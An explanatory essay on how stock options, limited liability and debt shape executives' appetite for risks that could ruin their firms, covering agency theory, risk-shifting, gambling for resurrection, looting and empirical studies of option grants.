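# When executives gain from risks that could destroy their firm

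## What does it mean for a leader's payoff to diverge from the firm's survival?

A firm's leaders are the executives or founders with the power to decide which risks it takes. The results affect leaders, owners, lenders, staff and people outside the firm in different ways. Economists treat this mismatch as part of agency theory, the study of what happens when one person acts on another's behalf. A leader may gain from a gamble that the firm might not survive, or may turn down a good gamble for fear of losing their job.

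Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes lenders $40 million, so its shares are worth $60 million. It is considering a product launch that has an 80 percent chance of raising the company's value to $150 million. If the launch fails, lawsuits and lost customers will leave the company worth nothing. On average the launch adds $20 million, since 80 percent of $150 million is $120 million. Everyone at the firm who owns shares will probably get richer, but there is a one in five chance that the firm will cease to exist. Whether the leader should go ahead depends on whose money and whose job one counts.

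The usual terms for this divergence come from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In an agency relationship, one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to do something for them and give the agent some power to decide. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the top manager is their agent. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what the principals would want. The principals can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can pay to offer guarantees of good conduct, but the agent's decisions will usually still differ somewhat from what the principals would want. Jensen and Meckling count the monitoring, the guarantees and the remaining loss as the cost of the relationship.

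### Limited liability and options

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Someone who puts $1,000 into a company that then collapses owing $50 million loses only the $1,000. Jensen and Meckling point out that the rule moves the risk to creditors rather than removing it. Creditors go unpaid if the company fails, so they charge higher interest. Their extreme case is an entrepreneur who has invested $10,000 and wants to borrow $100 million. Nobody would lend on those terms, because the entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to back long shots, since most of the winnings would go to the entrepreneur and most of the losses to the lender. They compare it to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own to lose.

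A call option has the same shape. It is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose the share price and the strike price are both $10. If the share rises to $15, the holder gains $5, and if it falls to $5, the holder doesn't buy and gets nothing. Economists call such a payoff convex because it gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall. The option's average payoff therefore depends on the size of the swings in the share price as well as their direction. If the share is equally likely to end at $9 or $11, the option pays 50 cents on average. If the share is equally likely to end at $0 or $20, the option pays $5 on average, although the share still averages $10.

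The two ideas combine in any company with debts. Following earlier work on option pricing, Jensen and Meckling treat the shareholders of an indebted firm as holders of a call option on the firm, with the debt as the strike price. Shareholders in the invented company will pay the lenders $40 million to keep it if it is worth more than that, and otherwise they can walk away. Their payoff is convex even if the company has never granted an option. A leader whose pay includes options holds an option on an option, but whether that makes a real person want more risk depends on more than the arithmetic.

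### Three conflicts of interest

People often use the term "reckless executives" for at least three different problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

A leader's interests can conflict with those of the shareholders. Jensen and Meckling began with everyday cases, such as comforts that a manager enjoys at the company's expense. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (Stulz 2025) restates the point with an owner-manager who holds a tenth of the shares and takes $1 of private benefit out of the firm. The owner-manager pays 10 cents of it, and the other shareholders pay 90. The same conflict arises in larger decisions. Jensen's later examples were oil companies with more cash than good places to drill, whose managers destroyed shareholders' wealth by spending the cash on unrelated businesses.

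A leader can gain from a risk that hurts shareholders when the leader's pay doesn't rise and fall in proportion to the value of the shares. If the launch's chance of success were only 50 percent, the shares, now worth $60 million, would be worth $55 million on average after the launch, so the shareholders should want to stop it. But suppose the leader owns no shares, only an option to buy 1 percent of them at today's price of $600,000. If the launch succeeds, that 1 percent will be worth $1.1 million and the option $500,000. If it fails, the option will be worth nothing, but it would also pay nothing if the launch didn't happen and the shares stayed at today's price. Leaving salary aside, the leader gains $250,000 on average from a launch that costs the shareholders $5 million on average.

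Shareholders can also be at odds with creditors, and here the leader may be perfectly loyal. Go back to the 80 percent launch, but suppose that success would make the company worth only $120 million. The average outcome is then $96 million, so the launch destroys $4 million of value. The shareholders still come out ahead: after repaying the debt they would have $80 million with a probability of 80 percent, or $64 million on average, against $60 million now. The lenders' $40 million shrinks to an average of $32 million. Taking risks whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall on creditors or others is known as risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling give the condition under which it pays:

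gain to shareholders = loss to creditors − fall in the firm's total value

With these numbers, the shareholders gain $4 million, which is the $8 million they take from the lenders minus the $4 million the gamble wastes. They profit from a wasteful gamble whenever the first amount exceeds the second. Jensen and Meckling add, though popular accounts tend to omit it, that lenders who foresee the gamble will pay less for the debt or write restrictions into the loan, so the owner who wanted to borrow bears much of the cost.

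Some evidence suggests that directors act differently depending on whom they owe duties to. In 1991 a court in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, ruled in the *Credit Lyonnais* case that directors of a firm near insolvency already owe duties beyond its shareholders. Lawyers widely took this as a new obligation toward creditors. It applied only to firms incorporated in Delaware, so the economists Bo Becker and Per Strömberg could compare those firms with others before and after the ruling. According to *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debt-holder Conflicts* (2012), a summary of their paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the Delaware firms reduced their operational and financial risk and invested more. The change appeared among firms at real risk of financial distress and hardly at all among firms with little debt, as one would expect if risk-shifting had been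 occurring. Average firm values rose modestly. The legal position seems not to have lasted, since the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) reads a 2007 Delaware Supreme Court decision as disagreeing with the 1991 opinion.

Finally, everyone in the firm can be at odds with people outside it. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware judge's opinion in a suit against Meta's directors, illustrates this with a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costlier, cleaner one. The owners collect all the extra profit from the dirty process, while the surrounding community shares the harm from the pollution. The manager, shareholders and lenders may agree completely. Tying the manager's pay more closely to the share price will not help the neighbours and could easily make things worse for them, because a manager who serves the shareholders faithfully picks the dirty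 process. The remedies Laster lists come from outside the firm: a ban, a tax equal to the harm, or subsidies for cleaner competitors.

### Whose interest is the firm's interest?

All this makes "the interest of the firm" hard to define. Jensen and Meckling thought it was a mistake to look for such an interest, because they saw a company as a legal fiction that connects contracts among people who want different things. They observed that people often treat companies as persons with intentions, though hardly anyone thinks of the wheat market that way.

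The disagreement is sharpest over survival. Suppose an investor has equal stakes in a thousand companies, each facing the original launch, with independent outcomes. If all of them went ahead, about 200 would fail and the other 800 would see their shares rise from $60 million to $110 million. The investor's portfolio would grow by almost half, and would be very unlikely to do much worse than that, so the investor wants every leader to go ahead. An engineer at one of the companies has only one job and a one-in-five chance of losing it, and might reasonably oppose the launch. A lender, who can get back at most $40 million, would certainly oppose it.

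In *Joy v. North*, a 1982 case that Laster discusses, the American judge Ralph Winter reasoned that the riskier choice may well be best for shareholders who spread their money, because larger gains in some stocks make up for heavy losses in others. Winter offered this as one reason for courts not to punish directors whose bets go wrong. James McRitchie went further in his suit against Meta, claiming that directors must serve investors as holders of the whole market, and Laster dismissed the case. Directors owe their duties to their own company's stockholders as holders of that company's stock, unless its charter provides otherwise.

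Even under that narrower rule, the original launch looks attractive because it raises the average value of this one company's shares from $60 million to $88 million. A leader who approves it has not betrayed the owners, who may be delighted, yet the company may still be gone in a year. A threat to the company's survival is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone's pay is flawed.

### Why economists first worried about caution

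For much of this subject's history, the worry was that managers would take too little risk. A manager's salary is fixed, so it doesn't grow much if the company doubles in value, but it stops if the company fails. Jensen and Meckling noted that such a salary resembles debt in some ways, and that a manager paid this way may favor creditors and avoid risk at the shareholders' expense. A chief executive with a good salary and no shares has little to gain from the launch and a 20 percent chance of losing the job.

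Conglomerate mergers seemed to show this caution. They join companies in unrelated businesses, which steadies the combined earnings. Shareholders gain little from that, since they can get the same steadiness by buying shares in both companies. Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, proposed that managers benefited instead. Managers cannot spread their employment across many firms as investors spread their money, and a merger lowers the risk of losing their jobs.

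That explanation may not describe those mergers very well. In *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998) reanalyzed Amihud and Lev's data from the 1960s and added new data from the 1980s. Neither set supported the original conclusions. They also found no sign that closer monitoring by owners changed what managers did, which raises doubts about agency theory more generally.

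Better evidence for the cautious manager came later, from laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, found that once such a law protected managers, they took steps that made their firms' shares less volatile and financial distress less likely, but also lowered the firms' value. Some of these steps were acquisitions of the kind Amihud and Lev had in mind. The acquirer's shares fell when the deals were announced, and the deals were most common where managers had the most to gain from lower risk. In an earlier draft, Gormley and Matsa (2014) estimated that diversifying acquisitions rose by more than a quarter relative to unaffected firms in the same state and industry. The deals were concentrated among firms with younger chief executives, who have long careers ahead of them, and larger inside shareholdings, which tie up a lot of the insiders' money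 in one firm. This design is more persuasive than comparing firms that merged with firms that didn't, because legislators decided when the protection arrived.

Jensen and Meckling suggested stock options in 1976 as a way to counter managers' caution by giving them "a claim on the upper tail of the outcome distribution", meaning a share of the very good results. In 1990 Jensen and Kevin Murphy argued that companies should stop paying their chief executives like bureaucrats, a case that Stulz counts among Jensen's best-known work. Early advocates favored options for their convexity, which now alarms critics of executive pay. Theorists have never quite agreed that options make managers take more risk. Heron and Lie (2016), in *Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?*, describe the predictions as equivocal, because executives already have an unusual amount of their money and working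 life invested in one company.

These arguments may apply differently to founders. The 1976 theory concerns an entrepreneur who sells part of a firm to outsiders. The 1976 paper acknowledges, and Stulz stresses, that it does not work out the case of a giant company whose managers own almost none of it. The argument about excessive caution fits those managers best. A founder with a large stake and a modest salary has different things to lose.

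### Firm-ending losses and catastrophes

In every example so far, the worst outcome has been a company worth nothing. Such a firm-ending loss destroys the company but leaves its leaders alive and free to keep what they own elsewhere. After the failed launch, the shareholders have lost $60 million, the lenders have lost $40 million, and the staff are looking for work. The leader has lost a job, some shares and perhaps a reputation, but still has a house, savings and the proceeds of any shares sold earlier, and may well start another company.

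A catastrophe is an outcome that kills or disempowers people on a large scale, including the firm's leaders. It matters in arguments about AI companies because the people who made the decision are among the victims. A chemical leak that kills hundreds of people near a plant, while the executives sit in a distant head office, is not a catastrophe in this sense. It is a much deadlier version of the polluting factory example, because it may or may not destroy the company but leaves its leaders physically unharmed.

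Most of the reasoning about limited liability and options does not apply when the risk is a catastrophe rather than the failure of one firm. An option cannot be worth less than zero, but that floor protects only the holder's money, and outside wealth helps only someone who is alive and free to spend it. Diversification stops working too. An investor with a thousand holdings could accept a thousand risky launches because one failure did not cause the others, but a catastrophe would hit all of the holdings at once, and very possibly the investor. McRitchie's complaint against Meta relied on a milder version of this idea, that someone who owns a slice of the whole economy can tolerate the failure of one company but not damage to everything else.

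## When do shares and options make a leader want more risk?

Someone who holds options on a firm can gain on average from a risk that lowers the firm's value, because an option's payoff is convex. Whether they want the risk also depends on how far the share price is above the strike price and on what else they own.

Suppose a firm with no debts is worth 100. Its leader can take a gamble that will leave the firm worth either 160 or nothing, with equal chance. The average outcome is 80, which is 20 less than the firm is worth now, so people who own only shares should refuse the gamble.

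Now give the leader options on the whole firm that are about to expire, and suppose that the leader is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payoff matters. With a strike price of 100, the options pay nothing if the firm stays as it is. After the gamble they pay 60 or nothing, which is 30 on average, so the leader accepts. With a strike price of 20, the options already pay 80. The gamble would turn that into 140 or nothing, an average of 70, and the same leader refuses. (Nobody holds options on a whole firm, but for options on 1 percent of it one can divide every figure by a hundred, including the leader's other wealth, and the choices stay the same.)

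The dividing line is a strike price of 40. The leader bears the whole 20 that the gamble wastes, but if the firm fails the leader never has to pay the strike price. A risk-neutral holder of options that are already worth something therefore accepts when

chance of failure × strike price > value that the gamble wastes

and half of 40 is exactly 20. Other holdings shift the line. Options with a strike price of 60 gain 10 on average from the gamble, while an equal number of shares loses 20, so a risk-neutral leader who holds both refuses. A job counts too. If failure would also cost the leader future salary worth 20, the average gain of 10 on the options disappears.

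### Delta and vega

Most executives' options have years to run, so their value today is more than what they would pay if they expired today. The usual way to estimate it is the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. For a share that pays no dividends, a call option is worth

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, r the safe interest rate and T the number of years until the option expires. The volatility, σ, measures how widely the share's yearly returns spread around their average. N(d) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below d.

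Delta is how much a leader's wealth changes when the share price changes. For one option it is N(d₁), which lies between 0 and 1. Vega is how much the leader's wealth changes when the share price becomes more volatile. For one option it is S·√T times the height of the bell curve at d₁. Researchers add up the deltas and vegas of all the leader's shares and options. They usually report delta in dollars for a 1 percent rise in the share price, and vega in dollars for a rise of one percentage point in volatility.

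Suppose the share price is 100, the option has a year left, the interest rate is zero and volatility is 40 percent. An option with a strike price of 100 is worth about 15.9. It gains about 0.58 when the share gains 1 (its delta) and about 0.39 when volatility rises by one percentage point (its vega). With a strike price of 60, the option is worth about 41.5, its delta is 0.93 and its vega is 0.13. With a strike price of 20, delta is almost exactly 1 and vega almost exactly zero. An option that is far "in the money", with a share price well above the strike price, is much like a share bought with a loan.

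Options also give more exposure to the share price per dollar than shares do. A dollar's worth of the options with a strike price of 100 gains or loses more than three and a half times as much as a dollar's worth of shares. In *Executive Equity Compensation and Incentives*, Core, Guay and Larcker (2003) cite data from the mid-1990s in which options made up about a third of the value of the median chief executive's shares and options, but about half of their sensitivity to the share price. They argue that everything an executive holds has to be measured, because the incentives from this year's grant bear little relation to those from earlier grants.

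Vega is a less reliable guide to what a leader wants. Black and Scholes priced options for investors who can trade freely. Their formula leaves out an investor's taste for risk because the investor can offset the option by trading the share. But Heron and Lie note that executives cannot sell their options, and that company policies stop them from fully hedging the exposure. The formula also takes volatility as given, whereas a leader can change it. *Managerial Incentives, Endogeneity, and Firm Value* drops the formula for this reason and models a manager choosing between a risky and a safe project. The choice depends on the manager's private information, dislike of risk and mix of wealth, as well as the strike price.

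### What a cautious leader would do

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, Smith and Stulz (1985) asked why some firms hedge, or pay for protection against swings in things like exchange rates, and others don't. Part of their answer is how the manager's wealth depends on the firm's value. A risk-averse manager whose wealth rises in a straight line with the firm's value will want to hedge as much as possible. If pay is mildly convex, so that the manager gains more from a rise in the firm's value than they lose from an equal fall, they will want to hedge only some of the risk. They will want no hedging at all only if pay is convex enough to overcome their dislike of risk.

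Lambert, Larcker and Verrecchia (1991), in *Portfolio Considerations in Valuing Executive-Compensation*, used this to value the whole pay package by its certainty equivalent. This is the sure sum that the manager would find just as good as the package, given everything else the manager owns. For a risk-averse manager, it is lower than the package's value to an outside investor, and it can fall as the share becomes more volatile, even though the Black-Scholes value rises.

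Suppose a leader offered the gamble worth 80 holds options with a strike price of 60. The options pay 40 without the gamble and either 100 or nothing with it. A risk-neutral leader accepts, since the gamble's average payoff is 50. Now suppose the leader has logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution in which every doubling of wealth is equally welcome. The certainty equivalent of a fifty-fifty gamble is then the square root of the product of the two outcomes.

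If the leader has outside wealth of 10, refusing leaves a total of 50. Accepting leads to 110 or 10, with a certainty equivalent of about 33, so the leader refuses. If the leader has outside wealth of 1,000, refusing leaves 1,040, while accepting leads to 1,100 or 1,000, with a certainty equivalent of about 1,049. This leader accepts, though the contract, the firm and the attitude to risk are the same, because the possible loss is less than 4 percent of the leader's total wealth, compared with 80 percent for the poorer leader.

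With these options, the leader switches from no to yes at outside wealth of 80, which is twice what the options would pay today. The strike price moves the switching point a long way:

| Strike price | Payoff without the gamble | Average payoff with it | Risk-neutral leader | Leader with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 70 | refuses | refuses at any wealth |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | indifferent | refuses at any wealth |
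| 50 | 50 | 55 | accepts | accepts if outside wealth is above 250 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | accepts | accepts if outside wealth is above 80 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | accepts | accepts if outside wealth is above 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | accepts | accepts with any outside wealth |

The strike price relative to the share price and the leader's outside wealth both change over a career. Companies usually set the strike price at the share price on the day of the grant, which corresponds to the bottom row. If the firm then does well, the same options move into the upper rows, and a leader who was eager to gamble becomes protective. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, worries about firms that still have risky but profitable projects at that stage. Under a traditional plan, the manager must wait years to exercise the options, however high the share price rises. Brisley proposes letting managers exercise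 more of them as the share price rises.

By contrast, a leader who sells some options or shares and puts the money elsewhere has more outside wealth and less at stake in the firm, and both changes make the remaining options a stronger incentive to gamble. Shareholders may want this if the leader has been turning down good projects, but in the example it leads the leader to take a bad one.

### Ross's three effects

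Stephen Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, worked out what a pay scheme does to the appetite for risk of anyone at all. Let w(S) be the leader's total wealth when the share price is S, and let A(w) measure how averse the leader is to small swings in wealth at that level. (For logarithmic utility, A is simply 1/w.) The leader's aversion to swings in the share price is then

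A(w) × w′(S) − w″(S) / w′(S)

where w′ is the slope of the pay scheme and w″ is how sharply it curves upward. A new grant of options can change the result in three ways.

Ross calls the reduction from w″ the convexity effect. The more sharply pay curves upward, the more the leader likes volatility. Most popular arguments about options rely only on this effect. The effect is strong near the strike price and fades as the option moves into the money, where the payoff is nearly a straight line.

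The slope w′ produces the magnification effect. With more options, any given move in the share price changes the leader's wealth more, so a risk-averse leader wants smaller moves. If the leader in the example has outside wealth of 100 and options with a strike price of 60, refusing is worth 140 and accepting about 141, so the leader narrowly accepts. With twice as many options, refusing is worth 180 and accepting about 173, so the leader refuses.

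The translation effect arises because a grant also changes the leader's wealth, and A may be higher or lower at the new level. Richer people usually mind a given dollar loss less, so options granted on top of existing pay should make them bolder. Options granted in place of a generous salary can make them more cautious. Billings, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, read Ross as warning that growing option wealth can make managers more cautious through this effect. That can happen only if a manager's aversion to a given dollar loss rises with wealth, which is the less common assumption. Magnification seems a better explanation for caution among managers with many options.

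Ross concluded that no convex pay scheme makes every risk-averse manager bolder. Any new scheme changes how much money the manager has at some share price. There could always be a manager who is fairly relaxed about money in general but dreads losses around that new level, perhaps because it just covers a mortgage. This manager's risk aversion, A, is very high at the new level and low at the old one. The contract fixes the convexity effect, so a large enough A will outweigh it. A board that grants options to encourage risk therefore has to know something about the person receiving them.

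Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, write that theory remains ambiguous about whether options make managers less cautious. But Shue (2011), in *Executive Compensation and the Incentives to Increase Firm Risk*, found that options increased risk on net at typical grant levels.

### A leader who can keep adjusting

Leaders can change course, which a single yes-or-no gamble leaves out. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager who controls a pool of assets and can raise or lower its volatility at any moment until a fixed date. On that date, the manager receives a fraction of any asset value above a strike price. The manager also has cash pay and outside wealth that do not depend on the result.

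Under the leader's best strategy, the option ends either far in the money or worthless. Any final value below the strike price pays the leader the same as zero, so the leader prefers a gamble between ruin and clear success to a middling result. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides, gives the condition for the upper end of the range of values the leader avoids. For options with a strike price of 60 and a leader with logarithmic utility, the condition implies that this range lies between 0 and about 111 if the leader has outside wealth of 10, and between 0 and about 426 if outside wealth is 1,000.

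The manager's choice of risk also depends on how the assets are doing. When the assets are doing very well, the manager moves toward the volatility they would choose for their own money, but as the assets fall toward zero, the chosen volatility grows without limit. In some conditions between those extremes, the manager takes less risk than they would with their own money. Carpenter also found that giving the manager more options leads them to reduce volatility if the value of the assets stays the same, which is another example of the magnification effect.

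The slides describe the model as closest to a hedge fund manager's problem, and as a simplified version of a finance chief's choice of how much to borrow. Few firms can adjust their risk as smoothly as the model assumes, and someone halfway through building a factory may be unable to change it at all. The model also depends on the manager being unable to hedge the option privately, because a manager who could sell off the exposure would want as much volatility as possible.

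### Shares in an indebted firm

Everything above about options also applies to the shares of an indebted firm, because those shares are in effect a call option on the firm's assets, with the debt as the strike price. Robert Merton set out the pricing in 1974.

The gamble worth 80 can therefore be tempting even without executive options. Suppose the firm worth 100 has debts of 60. Its shares are worth 40, and after the gamble they would be worth 100 or nothing, an average of 50. Shareholders gain 10 on average, while the lenders' claim falls from 60 to an average of 30. With debts of only 20, the shares would fall from 80 to an average of 70, and shareholders would want the leader to refuse. The condition for risk-neutral option holders also applies here, with the debt in place of the strike price, so shareholders gain on average from this gamble once debts exceed 40.

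If a change in strategy makes the firm's value more volatile without changing its average, shareholders gain what lenders lose. The amounts are tiny for a healthy firm. If a firm is worth 100 and owes 20, volatility has almost no effect on the value of its shares. Core and colleagues cite evidence that volatility matters to the value of ordinary shares only in the most financially distressed firms.

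A leader who holds shares may still refuse risks that shareholders want. If the firm owes 60, a leader who owns all of it and has logarithmic utility and outside wealth of 10 faces the same figures as the cautious option holder. This leader turns the gamble down, which protects the lenders. Options on the shares can remove that protection. If the leader instead holds options with a strike price of 40, today's value of the shares, they pay only when the firm is worth more than 100. The leader is then in the position shown in the bottom row of the table.

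### Gambling for resurrection

The temptation is greatest when the firm is already insolvent. Suppose the firm with debts of 60 has fallen in value to 50. If the leader closes it now, the lenders receive 50 and the shareholders nothing. The leader could instead stake everything on a project with a one in ten chance of making the firm worth 80 and a nine in ten chance of making it worthless. The firm would then be worth 8 on average, 42 less than if it closed now. The shareholders would still prefer the project, because they would receive 2 on average instead of nothing, while the lenders' average would fall from 50 to 6.

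Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It requires that shareholders, or a leader acting for them, still control the firm after their stake has become worthless, because lenders who saw the gamble would close the firm. Gambling can also attract a leader who owns no shares. A salary makes a leader cautious as long as caution will keep the salary coming, but if the firm is about to close anyway, the leader is better off taking a gamble that has a one in ten chance of saving the job.

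Leaders of failing firms don't always have an incentive to take more risk. Slides at NYU Stern include Itamar Drechsler's model of hedge fund managers who earn a performance fee only when the fund passes its previous peak. Investors dismiss the manager if the fund falls too far below that peak. The managers are risk-neutral, so any caution they show comes from their circumstances. A manager cuts risk as the fund approaches the limit if dismissal is strict, the alternatives are poor, and it pays to keep the fund alive and collect the regular management fee. A manager who has a lucrative alternative and would earn little by playing safe takes more risk as the fund falls. As with the options, the incentive depends heavily on what the leader would still have after failure.

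### Looting

Akerlof and Romer (1993) showed in *Looting* that owners can do better by bankrupting a solvent firm on purpose, if they can first take out more than it is worth. This is worse than gambling for resurrection, because someone who gambles still hopes the firm will survive.

In the simplest version of the model, V is what the firm is really worth after its debts, and M is the most that the owners can pay themselves before anyone stops them. The owners do best by running the firm well if M is less than V, but if M is greater, they do best by borrowing, paying themselves M and leaving the lenders with the unpaid debts. Once they decide to do this, a dollar they can take out today is still worth a dollar to them, but a dollar the firm might earn later is worth nothing, since it would go to the lenders.

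Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 90, so V is 10. If lax accounting lets the owner take out 15, the owner gains 5 compared with running the bank honestly, and whoever guarantees the deposits loses 5. Now suppose some terrible loans would destroy 30 of the bank's assets but produce paper profits that let the owner take out 18. The owner makes the loans because 18 is more than 15. This destroys 30 to gain the owner another 3, and the guarantor's loss rises from 5 to 38.

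Ordinary lenders would not keep lending on such terms, so Akerlof and Romer looked for cases where the government guaranteed the debt. Their main case was the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many government-insured lenders (thrifts) became insolvent. Other economists had mostly blamed excessive risk-taking by owners who could keep the gains and leave the losses to the insurer. Akerlof and Romer objected that a gambler would still care how the business was run, because every bad loan reduces the winnings if the gamble pays off. Many thrifts kept poor records, did not check what borrowers told them and sometimes lent without a loan application. Owners had no reason to take these precautions if they expected the thrift to fail.

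For example, a thrift would lend an inexperienced property developer enough to buy land, build on it and collect a fee, and also to pay the thrift's own charges and the first few years of interest. The developer put in no money and could walk away from the loan. Because the interest rate was very high and the payments came out of the loan, the thrift reported excellent profits for several years, and its owners could take money out before the developer defaulted. Some of the finished buildings in Texas were so poor that they were bulldozed.

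Much of this was illegal, so Akerlof and Romer extended the model to include fraud. Owners loot if what they can extract, legally or not, minus the expected cost of lawsuits and prosecution, exceeds V. Owning a firm does not keep a leader from looting it. Regulators had long prohibited concentrated ownership of thrifts, and abuse became easier in the 1980s when a rule change let a single person own one. Managers of some thrifts with widely scattered shareholders could have made those shareholders much richer by looting, but did not, because they wanted to keep their jobs and reputations.

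## Do stock options make executives take more risk in practice?

Stock options probably do make executives take more risk on average, but the effect is modest, and it may weaken or even reverse for an executive who already holds many options. Most of the evidence comes from large American companies. Researchers compare chief executives' option holdings with their companies' share price volatility, borrowing and research spending.

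Early studies linked executives' stock options to greater risk. DeFusco, Johnson and Zorn reported in 1990 that shares were more volatile at companies whose executives had more options. Wayne Guay found in 1999 that volatility also rises with the vega of a chief executive's total holdings, including options from earlier years. A 2006 study by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, as Billings and colleagues summarize it, linked higher vega to more spending on research and development (R&D), less on property and equipment, and more debt.

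None of this shows that the options caused the risk. A company with many risky but promising projects may grant options so that its chief executive will pursue them, and its shares would be volatile anyway. Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2015), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, add two more possibilities. A cautious board may grant few options and also encourage managers to protect the company against price swings, and cautious managers may seek out companies that pay few options. Carline and colleagues also point out that share volatility is an input to the formula for vega, so the two can move together even if nobody changes their behavior.

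Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) tried to separate cause from effect by estimating equations for pay and risk at the same time, and found that pay and risk influence each other. But the method works only if some things that affect pay have no direct effect on risk. According to Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, the 2006 study had to make the implausible assumption that the riskiness of a company's business environment does not affect which projects it chooses. Later researchers looked instead for natural experiments, which are events that changed pay or risk for reasons unrelated to how much risk the company wanted.

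### Grants on a fixed schedule

The best of these experiments relies on the fact that many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time. A fixed-value plan gives the chief executive options worth the same amount each year, while a fixed-number plan gives the same number of options each year. Suppose the first year's grant is 28,128 options worth $1 million, and the share price then rises by 20 percent. In the second year, the fixed-value plan grants 23,440 options, still worth $1 million, while the fixed-number plan grants another 28,128, now worth $1.2 million.

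*How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) uses this habit in two ways, with data on chief executives of the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index from 1992 to 2010. The first design looks only at fixed-value plans, in which the value of the grant stays flat during a cycle and usually jumps when a new cycle starts. Because an executive might renegotiate early in a good year, Shue and Townsend predicted each start from the length of the executive's previous cycle instead of using the actual date. Consecutive cycles had the same length in 90 percent of cases. In the predicted years, the value of new options rose about 15 percent more than in other years.

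The second design leaves out the starting years and compares the two kinds of plan in the middle of a cycle. When share prices rise across an industry, executives on fixed-number plans automatically receive more valuable options, while those on fixed-value plans don't. Few people can predict an industry's returns, so the timing of these increases is close to random.

The two designs, each with more than 3,500 yearly observations, produced similar results. In the first, a 10 percent increase in the value of new options made the company's shares 3.8 percent more volatile over the following year. In the second, the same increase raised volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 percent, depending on the period used to measure it. These are percentages of the existing volatility, so a company whose share volatility was 29 percent a year, the median in the first design, would go to about 30 percent.

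A larger option grant raises both vega and delta, so this is the net effect on risk-taking, including any caution from Ross's magnification effect. Boards need to know the net effect because they usually decide how many options to grant, not how much vega to add while holding delta constant.

Much of the extra volatility came from borrowing. A company with more debt has more volatile shares even if its business is unchanged, because lenders are owed a fixed amount and shareholders absorb the swings in what is left. With 10 percent more options, total debt rose by 1.3 percent, and the chance that the company increased its debt that year rose by 3 or 4 percentage points. NBER's *Option Grants and CEO Risk-Taking* (2017), a summary of the paper, calls borrowing the primary cause of the extra volatility, but by Shue and Townsend's estimates, debt accounts for slightly less than half of it. They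 found no clear change in R&D or other investment, so the source of the rest is uncertain.

Gormley and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this work, arguing that boards may choose the type and length of a plan with its consequences in mind. That is possible, but it would affect the two designs differently, because the first never compares one type of plan with the other and the second does not use the starting dates. Shue and Townsend also found no significant change in volatility in predicted starting years when option grants did not rise. When executives were on neither type of plan, companies that used fixed-number plans at other times reacted to industry returns much like those that used fixed-value plans.

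The effect was three to five times larger when the new grant was big relative to the executive's existing options. It was about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Shue and Townsend warn that a very large grant to an undiversified executive might reduce risk. They also note that volatility and debt among large public companies stayed roughly stable during the study period, so options cannot have been the main influence on either.

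### A sudden rise in danger

Gormley and colleagues studied changes in risk rather than changes in pay. The US government's National Toxicology Program publishes a list of substances that cause cancer. When it adds a chemical that a company's workers have already handled, the company faces the unexpected possibility of lawsuits and costly regulation. This raises what economists call left-tail risk, the chance of a very bad result, without raising the chance of a good one. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical liability at about 5 percent of a company's assets, enough to multiply the median exposed company's probability of financial distress by 30.

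The study compared 143 companies in exposed industries with 341 unexposed companies in similar lines of business, around listings between 1985 and 2004. Executives could respond by making their companies safer in other ways, and the study tested whether those with more convex pay did less of this. The study used vega from before the listing, so the new danger could not have influenced it.

The variance of exposed companies' share returns (the square of their volatility) rose by about 0.10 on average, compared with a sample average of 0.23. Where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, variance rose by a further 0.05. These chief executives also added less to the company's cash, cut R&D less, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business to steady earnings. They seem to have reduced debt less too, but that result disappeared once the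 researchers controlled for other features of the companies. By contrast, a high delta was associated with larger cuts in debt and larger cash reserves.

The risk in this experiment came from outside the company rather than from the executives' own decisions, and options made them less eager to protect the company from it. Carline and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2009 study by Angie Low, in which companies whose chief executives had low vega reduced risk after gaining protection from takeovers.

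The design's weakness is that vega was not assigned at random. A bold executive might both accept a lot of options and stay calm about a lawsuit. Gormley and colleagues controlled for the executive's age and tenure and the company's debt and risk of bankruptcy, and the main results held. They also argue that boards should give more convex pay to cautious executives, which would hide the effect rather than create it, but they concede that they cannot rule out boldness as the explanation. Shue and Townsend object that the ideal test would change the options while keeping the company's environment the same.

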